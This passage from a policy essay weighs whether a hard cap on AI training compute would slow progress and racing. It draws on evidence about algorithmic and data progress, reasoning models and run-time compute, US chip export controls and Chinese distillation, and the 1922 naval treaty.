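These two innovations are central to the strongest evidence against Barnett's conclusion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed the components of a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including other papers' estimates for improvements they did not test, the total gain was still less than 100-fold, while the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

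Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that some improvements grow with scale. At one level of error, an LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer. At a lower level of error, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the transformer's advantage was 352-fold. Together, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws accounted for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

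If they are right, much of the apparent progress from new methods came from developers using a few old ones on ever larger runs. A cap that stopped runs from growing would also stop that part of the progress, and the erosion table would be much too pessimistic. Researchers might also miss new methods whose benefits appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress, perhaps substantially.

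But their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to runs up to 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most efficiency gains come from scale.

Better data may be the explanation. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and practice questions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the models and datasets of 2019 with those of later years. On what they call a naive reading, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

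A cap on training runs would do little to stop companies from filtering web pages or paying experts to write problems. Some of the measured gain from better data is narrow, though, because developers choose data that resembles the benchmarks. Millidge suspects that the older Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of compute. They estimate how easily research labor can replace compute, and get opposite answers from two models. In the first, labor replaces compute readily. The second accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments near the frontier, and finds extra labor almost useless without extra compute. They had little data to choose between the two.

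Even a real bottleneck may leave room for fast progress. A standard formula in economics, with equal weight on compute K and labor L, gives research output as

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with all three set to 1 at today's levels. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With K fixed and L growing without limit, Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, output can rise at most 32-fold, and at ρ = −1 it can only double. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a research note that Forethought published in 2025, gives a limit of about 30 for the first case and quotes Epoch AI as saying that nobody has a good estimate of the key parameter.

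Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats three compute shortages as separate possible bottlenecks: compute for experiments, for training, and for running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the first two out of its model and defers a full account to later research.

Most of this dispute concerns a fixed total amount of compute, but a hard cap limits the size of each training run, not the number of runs. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete nearly 1,600 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, each with 25,000 times the compute behind the original transformer paper. It could test every idea at the full legal size, and it wouldn't need to know whether a method works at 10^27 FLOP, since nobody could legally train a model that large. A shortage of experiments therefore seems a weak reason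 to expect research to stall under such a cap. A much better reason is the loss of gains that come only with larger runs.

### What companies would compete over

If most gains in efficiency come from scale, a fixed cap would limit the payoff from racing for years. The best legal model would improve slowly, no company could get far ahead, and governments could lower the cap cautiously as evidence came in.

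The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues is less favorable. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 points a year, a cap would slow progress by a little under half, and a gain as large as that between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would take just under two years. This assumes that methods would keep improving at their past rate, which Gundlach and colleagues doubt.

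Companies would then compete for better methods, and a lead in methods might matter more than it does now. Without a cap, a company with poor methods can partly compensate with a larger run, as xAI is widely believed to have done with Grok 3. Under a cap, every company's largest run is the same size, so the one with the best methods has the best model. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a company six months ahead would have about 2.4 times the effective compute of its rivals.

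How long such a lead lasts depends on how quickly rivals can catch up. Scher's high catch-up rates suggest that they can do so quickly, which would make the lead less valuable. But catching up is easiest for developers who can train on the leader's outputs, and a leader can restrict access. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Keeping the best model entirely in-house would make catching up even harder.

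Governments would also find a race for methods harder to monitor than a race for chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but a better training method can fit in a short document, and a rival government may learn of it only when a model trained under the cap is surprisingly strong.

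## Reasoning models: capability gained after pre-training and at run time

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than its earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Yet it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer calculates that pre-training would have taken 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had scaled GPT-5 up as much as earlier GPT models. GPT-5 is therefore an exception to the premise that a much stronger model needs a much larger training run. The extra ability came from post-training and longer reasoning at run time, which a cap on training compute may cover only partly or not at all.

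### How GPT-5 did more with less

In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. From about September 2024, developers used this method to teach models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first of these reasoning models.

Until then, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. As a rough illustration, a model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

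OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and the company would have needed more high-quality training problems. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were already better at coding, and in this case the pressure of the race led it to use less training compute.

These savings soon run out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training would catch up in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

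OpenAI did return to larger runs. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's largest training run. OpenAI's president called it the first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days and estimates its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. At H100 speed and 50 percent utilization, 100,000 GPUs would perform 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Astra's chips are newer and faster, so the run may have approached or exceeded Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. Nvidia's chief executive expects the next run to use 400,000 GPUs.

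### Spending compute at run time

A model writes its reasoning in small pieces of text called tokens, and each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for every parameter in use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion parameters at a time, so a million tokens take roughly 10^16 FLOP, or one five-hundred-millionth of its training compute. A user can make the reasoning a thousand times longer and still use very little compute compared with the training run.

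Longer reasoning can help a great deal at first, but the gains later shrink. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from about 20 to 80 percent as run-time compute grows a hundredfold. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 55 points on a general index at "xhigh" effort and 57 at "max".

Another way to spend more is to let the model try a problem several times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code:

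| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Four attempts cost roughly four times as much as one. If Sol's failures had been random, four attempts would have solved about 96 percent of the tasks. It solved far fewer, so it must have failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks. Even with four attempts, Sol did worse than Astra did with one. The test also counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a user needs some way to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes and hard for a business plan.

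Developers can also have many copies of a model work together. Infobae reports that when Astra is given a hard task, a lead agent proposes an approach and coordinates other agents that test alternatives and check results in parallel. Changes to the software around a model can also raise its performance without changing the trained model itself. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard test, which deletes its reasoning after each move, and 99.9 percent when it could keep that reasoning.

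### How far run time can replace training

Toby Ord thinks these methods could undermine rules based on training compute. His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more compute at run time. With those numbers, a model at MIRI's cap would match one at Aguirre's cap.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests this on published benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, which has a stake in the answer. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He describes this as a 25-fold difference, but his token counts give only 14-fold. If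 the same ratio held over three tenfold cuts in training compute, models would need about 16,000 times as many tokens using his 25-fold figure, or 3,000 times using the 14-fold one. Ord's figure of 10,000 is within this range.

However, the data don't support repeating the exchange that many times. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examines, scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any given token budget. He concludes that training compute still limits what a model can do. But the number of tokens at which scores level off has generally grown over time, and his analysis does not cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them. He also counts tokens instead of operations. Smaller models use fewer operations per token, so replacing training with longer reasoning may take less compute than his figures suggest.

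How well run-time compute can substitute for training compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compares gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, which took about a ninth as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On a test that simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. A cap on training would therefore still let companies improve performance by using more compute at run time, but much more on some tasks than on others.

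Astra's results also suggest that training still matters. OpenAI reports that on a test of operating a computer, Astra, the better-trained model, scored 72.6 percent in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 percent in about 75 minutes. This casts doubt on the assumption in Ord's scenario that pre-trained models would improve only slowly beyond GPT-5.

### Turning long reasoning into a better model

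Long reasoning is more of a problem for a cap when developers use its results to train new models. Ord describes a loop called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a developer runs a model for a long time to get better answers than it could give quickly. The developer then trains a new model to give those answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model.

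AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned this way. It began with random moves. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to play better than it could without one. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen. Within 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, it reached a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. With the search switched off it still rated 3,055, so training had moved much of the ability from run time into the model.

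Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program can learn from every game which moves worked. Mathematics and programming are similar, because a computer can often check the answer. Ord is unsure whether the loop would work for language models in general. In October 2025 he noted reports that OpenAI had trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, but he had seen no laboratory succeed with the full loop. Franzen says Astra is the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a major part in supervising training, but that is not evidence that the loop sustains itself.

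Running models is becoming cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell about 73-fold a year at the median. Other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold and 32,000-fold. Developers also make models smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size for their training compute, and smaller models can generate data more cheaply.

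### Which operations a cap counts

Which of these operations a cap covers depends on its definition of training:

| Operation | Cap on the final training run alone | Aguirre's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Depends on the wording | Counted |
| Generating the training data with an AI model | Not counted | Counted, unless people have changed the data significantly |
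| Training the model that generated the data | Not counted | Counted, with the same exception |
| Experiments that people discard | Not counted | Not counted |
| Long reasoning for a user | Not counted | Counted for each answer separately |

Even where long reasoning counts, a million tokens add almost nothing to 10^27 FLOP, and the next answer starts again from the training total.

How a cap treats generated data matters much more. Suppose a developer uses a model the same size as the one it is training to generate a hundred attempts at each problem, and keeps only the best one. Each token it keeps takes 200 operations per parameter to produce and the usual 6 to train on. A cap that counted only the training would leave out 97 percent of the compute.

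Under Aguirre's definition, compute also adds up across rounds. A model that starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP could go through ten rounds of 5 × 10^25 before it reached his cap. If each round counted as a separate run, the rounds could continue indefinitely. The definition is harder to apply when a company saves the best answers it gives customers and later trains on them. The compute used to serve customers would then count retroactively as training, though nobody could have known this from the records made at the time.

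According to Ord, Grok 4's post-training took on the order of 10^26 FLOP, about a thousand times MIRI's separate limit on post-training. MIRI's treaty would therefore rule out reinforcement learning on that scale, but it would not prevent reasoning models altogether. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that teaching a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little extra training. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across small sites than other training, because the chips need to exchange updates less often.

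### A speed limit or a limit on the whole company

Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 FLOP/s for any one system, is meant to restrain run-time computation, but it still allows a great deal. A model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time needs about 10^12 operations per token. At a tenth of the permitted speed, it could write ten million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second each. The limit would not stop one copy from reasoning for weeks, so it would matter mainly for very large groups of agents and how quickly they could work.

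It also requires inspectors to decide where one system ends and another begins. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data center has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, roughly fifteen times what Aguirre's limit allows one system. Its owner could divide it into fifteen clusters and argue that each was a separate system, even if they all worked on one project, exchanging only text.

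A limit on a company's total compute would avoid this question. It would count all fifteen clusters, the generated data and the discarded experiments. Other caps omit the experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Outsiders already try to measure companies' total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading developers.

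But a limit on total compute would restrict a company that runs a harmless service for millions of people as much as one that trains dangerous models. It would also let a company stop serving customers and put its whole allowance into one enormous training run. It would therefore have to accompany a cap on training runs, unless it applied only to research compute, as in some proposals from late 2026.

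### A leak in the cap, or an expensive lead

Some writers therefore consider rules based on training compute inadequate by themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view that training-compute thresholds remain useful for choosing which models to examine, but that governments also need rules for run time. This view fits a threshold better than a hard cap, which permits everything below it. Ord expects run-time computation to be harder for governments to monitor because it doesn't need one huge data center.

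Ord's analysis also gives the main counterargument. A company pays once to train a better model that it can use for every customer, but it pays for long reasoning with every use. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first AI systems as capable as human workers might cost more than the workers. A company that got ahead through long reasoning would gain less than one with a better model, because it could not immediately take over a market. Rivals with similar models and enough chips could also match it by spending as much.

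Reinforcement learning does not easily remove the cost of run-time compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In the o1 chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain from 100 times more run-time compute. He therefore expects most further progress from reasoning methods to require longer and more expensive answers.

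Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, and methods have probably improved since. It also argues that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, reaching 27 percent took about 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

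Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that the cost of running models has grown partly because they now do larger tasks. In a separate post, Redwood estimates that leading models cost about 3 percent as much as a human on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share has not risen. If so, the cost of run-time compute is a weaker restraint than Ord suggests.

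These objections suggest that a cap would be less effective at limiting capability. At Epoch AI's rate of cost decline, an ability that needs 100 times the normal spending today would cost the normal amount in two to three years. A cap would probably slow this decline, though, because part of it depends on copying from new and stronger models.

Companies probably have less reason to race for an expensive advantage that rivals can soon match than for a better model, provided that the cap also covers the data used to train the next model. Otherwise a company could turn its spending on long reasoning into a lasting lead. Governments may care less about the cost. Ord expects the first danger to come from people who increase run-time compute perhaps 100,000-fold for a few important tasks. An intelligence agency trying to break into one network doesn't need to serve millions of customers, and it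 could afford a price per task that no company would pay.

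## Chip export controls: how Chinese developers compete with less compute

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, so their record is the closest thing to a test of how companies respond to limited compute.

Export controls are an imperfect test of a hard cap. They bind only one side, so Chinese developers follow American companies that are still free to train larger models. They limit chips, not training runs, so a company may still put every chip it has into one enormous run. And whoever gets ahead can still gain as much as before. The controls are also not the only cause of the shortage. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan also blames limited capital, and the Chinese government has kept out some American chips to help Chinese chipmakers.

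### The rules since 2022

After the US tightened its first rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US began requiring a license for them in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports.

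Much the same happened with the more powerful H200. President Trump agreed to sales in December 2025, and from January 2026 the Commerce Department judged applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, the chips had to pass tests in the US, and they faced a 25 percent tariff on the way.

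*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licenses. Each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them.

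Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier official guidance had left such rentals outside the export rules. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply chips to any data center that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule counts linked data centers together and applies to chips already installed. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

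The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 50 percent utilization, that many chips would take a month to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and about 85 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27. The rule prevents frontier training on rented chips but allows fairly large runs by anyone prepared to wait.

### More from each chip

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, became famous in January 2025 with a model that rivaled the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

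The $6 million figure is for V3, the base model DeepSeek used to make its reasoning model R1. Training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.8 million chip-hours at H100 speed and 30 percent utilization. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, so the claimed cost is about what DeepSeek would have paid to rent chips for the final run. It excludes experiments, failed runs, salaries and the further training that produced R1. The omitted costs are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

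DeepSeek's R1 seems to have been trained efficiently. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek could save on the search for the idea as well as on the training. Several companies followed OpenAI within months, some with several times less compute.

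A shortage of compute could also push researchers towards risky ideas that save it, while a company planning a huge run may prefer proven methods. But Epoch AI doubts that companies short of compute innovate faster. Testing whether a method works at scale takes many chips, and richer companies can pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, especially those behind openly published models. Scott Alexander goes further in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), arguing that Chinese models are no more compute-efficient than American ones.

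Chinese companies are still trying to compete with less compute. In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like models with two to three trillion.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation gives companies short of compute a more clearly one-sided advantage. DeepSeek tried it with R1 as the teacher and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, as the students. Epoch AI compares the results:

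| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest lost more than half. The savings also depended heavily on the test, with distillation cutting the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on the science questions and by orders of magnitude on a different mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that across a broad range of tasks, distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold but less than tenfold. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that the student still has to be trained, so a company's gain depends on its own compute as well as on how many outputs it can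 collect.

Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making such claims, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

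American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data as a result. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, doubts that these measures will be enough. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. When Claude writes software, the code and the commands it runs remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can test that code automatically and train on what works.

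ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader, because distillation is only part of the advantage of following. American companies pay high prices for new datasets and collections of training problems, which sellers offer much more cheaply some months later. A company that waits can also learn through published research, gossip and theft.

### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

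Chinese companies have also obtained many of the chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two separate estimates. For the first, it added up reported diversions and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

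The two methods roughly agree, but both rely on guesses about what has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Still, 660,000 H100s at 50 percent utilization could in principle reach Aguirre's cap in five weeks if someone assembled them in one place. This suggests that enforcing a cap by tracking chips could be difficult, although American officials have lacked the inspections inside China that a treaty would allow.

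Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them into China. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Epoch AI puts the smuggled share at about a third. Part of the difference may come from how the two organizations count rented chips.

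Domestic chips are a slower substitute. In testimony on the technology race, David Feith notes that IFP expects Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and struggle to make the fast memory that AI chips need. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of this memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

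Forecasts of the Chinese market are much more favorable to domestic producers. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects them to take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026, while the bank UBS doesn't expect them to reach about that share of all AI processors until 2028. Even if TrendForce is right, the Chinese market is short of chips, so a large share of it may represent little computing power.

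### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months since an American model was first as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with earlier closed models. The American and British governments also assessed Kimi K3, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

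| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, cyber abilities | About 6 months |

These figures may understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this.

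Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, however, concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. This could still be consistent with a six-month lag, because the last few points may take that long to gain.

ChinaTalk also asks how far behind Chinese models would be without American ones to follow. It accepts a present lag of six to seven months and relies on IFP's calculation for the rest. IFP starts from an estimate that the leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, rented chips included. From the past relation between compute and capability, it calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio R is worth about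 3.25 months:

Expected lead in months = 3.25 × log2(R)

IFP then estimates from evidence such as the R1 experiments that distillation recovers about 6.5 months. On this scale, having four times the chips would yield the same gain. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together recover somewhat more, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them.

Nobody has observed the gap of 13 to 14 months, because every Chinese developer has had American models to learn from. The calculation also depends on how well past trends describe a company held to a sixteenth of its rival's compute. Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, while IFP's scale gives about 11 months. If Alexander is right, Chinese companies gain more from following American developers, or from better methods, than IFP thinks.

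### What scarcity changed

The shortage of chips has changed how Chinese developers compete, but it has not stopped them. Developers have put more effort into efficient designs, distillation and foreign data centers, and many have released their models openly, which has made the models popular abroad. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. Slowing down would be risky for the startups, because they make no profit and need new models to raise money.

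Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts weaker models for about a decade while it builds up its chip industry and tries to get ahead in using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A cap on training runs would restrict these uses no more than export controls do. It might encourage them, because the best models would improve more slowly and companies would have more time to put them to use.

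This is good evidence that limiting one input moves competition to other inputs, but much weaker evidence about whether a cap would reduce the incentive to race. Chinese companies know that American companies can still build much stronger models, so the controls don't assure them that waiting is safe. A cap that also bound American companies would be intended to give them that assurance.

The American measures against distillation also make a lead last longer. In Gan's model, a lead of 6.5 months multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by about 1.6, and a lead of 13 months by about 2.7. The measures could therefore increase the pressure on American companies to race too.

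### Following a leader who has to stop

Many of the substitutes for compute that worked for China depended on American companies that faced no limit. If every developer were capped, nobody could train a new and much stronger model for others to copy. Distillation would eventually stop providing most of the 6.5 months of progress that IFP attributes to it.

Events in November 2026 offer a partial test, because American companies had made distillation harder just as Washington restricted rented chips. Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its foreign compute. Tencent's president has said publicly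 that its model training will slow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the overall gap could widen to nine months.

These reports support the view that Chinese companies depended on both American models and American chips, but they can't show how much each mattered. Most of the delays are forecasts, and a company that misses a deadline has an incentive to blame the US government. Chinese companies are also adapting again, with Moonshot starting to distill models from Google and Meta now that data from OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to get. One uncapped company with an accessible model may be enough for followers to keep distilling.

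A cap would not end distillation immediately either, because models trained before it would still exist. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, well below the 10^22 at which MIRI's treaty begins to require approval. Even Aguirre's cap, which counts the teacher's compute, would permit copies of most existing models. Followers could therefore keep using distillation to catch up with the best existing models for some time, though not to overtake them.

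By the same reasoning, slowing down alone is less dangerous for the US than the race argument suggests. On IFP's scale, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months. According to ChinaTalk, limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have no new models to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change.

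A common cap on training runs would remove American companies' advantage of larger runs, but they would still have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers for experiments and for serving customers. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Heim argued that total compute capacity would matter more than a temporary tie between the best models.

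## Naval and missile treaties that capped one kind of weapon

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, and SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement between the US and the Soviet Union, capped missile launchers. Both are closer to a hard cap than export controls are, because the main rivals accepted limits together. Each treaty capped one expensive weapon but did not limit close substitutes.

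### The battleship cap of 1922

After the First World War, the US was building towards a fleet at least as large as Britain's. Japan believed it had to respond to American construction, and Britain could not afford a race but also could not accept having the second-largest fleet. Under the treaty, all three countries abandoned their building programs for capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). The treaty named the ships each country could keep and capped their total tonnage. The table combines that list, from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), with estimates of the planned fleets from *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982).

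| Country | Capital ships expected by 1923–24 under 1919 plans | Ships kept under the treaty | Tonnage ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 18 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 43 | 20 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 22 | 10 | 315,000 | 3 |

The three navies kept 48 capital ships instead of 100. France and Italy each had a ceiling of 175,000 tons, a ratio of 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

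The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser, destroyer and submarine to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

### The race in cruisers

Designers soon sought the most powerful ship that did not count as a capital ship, which led to the heavy cruiser of just under 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. *Treaty Cruiser* observes that the treaty created a minimum as well as a maximum, since no navy wanted cruisers weaker than those its rivals could legally build.

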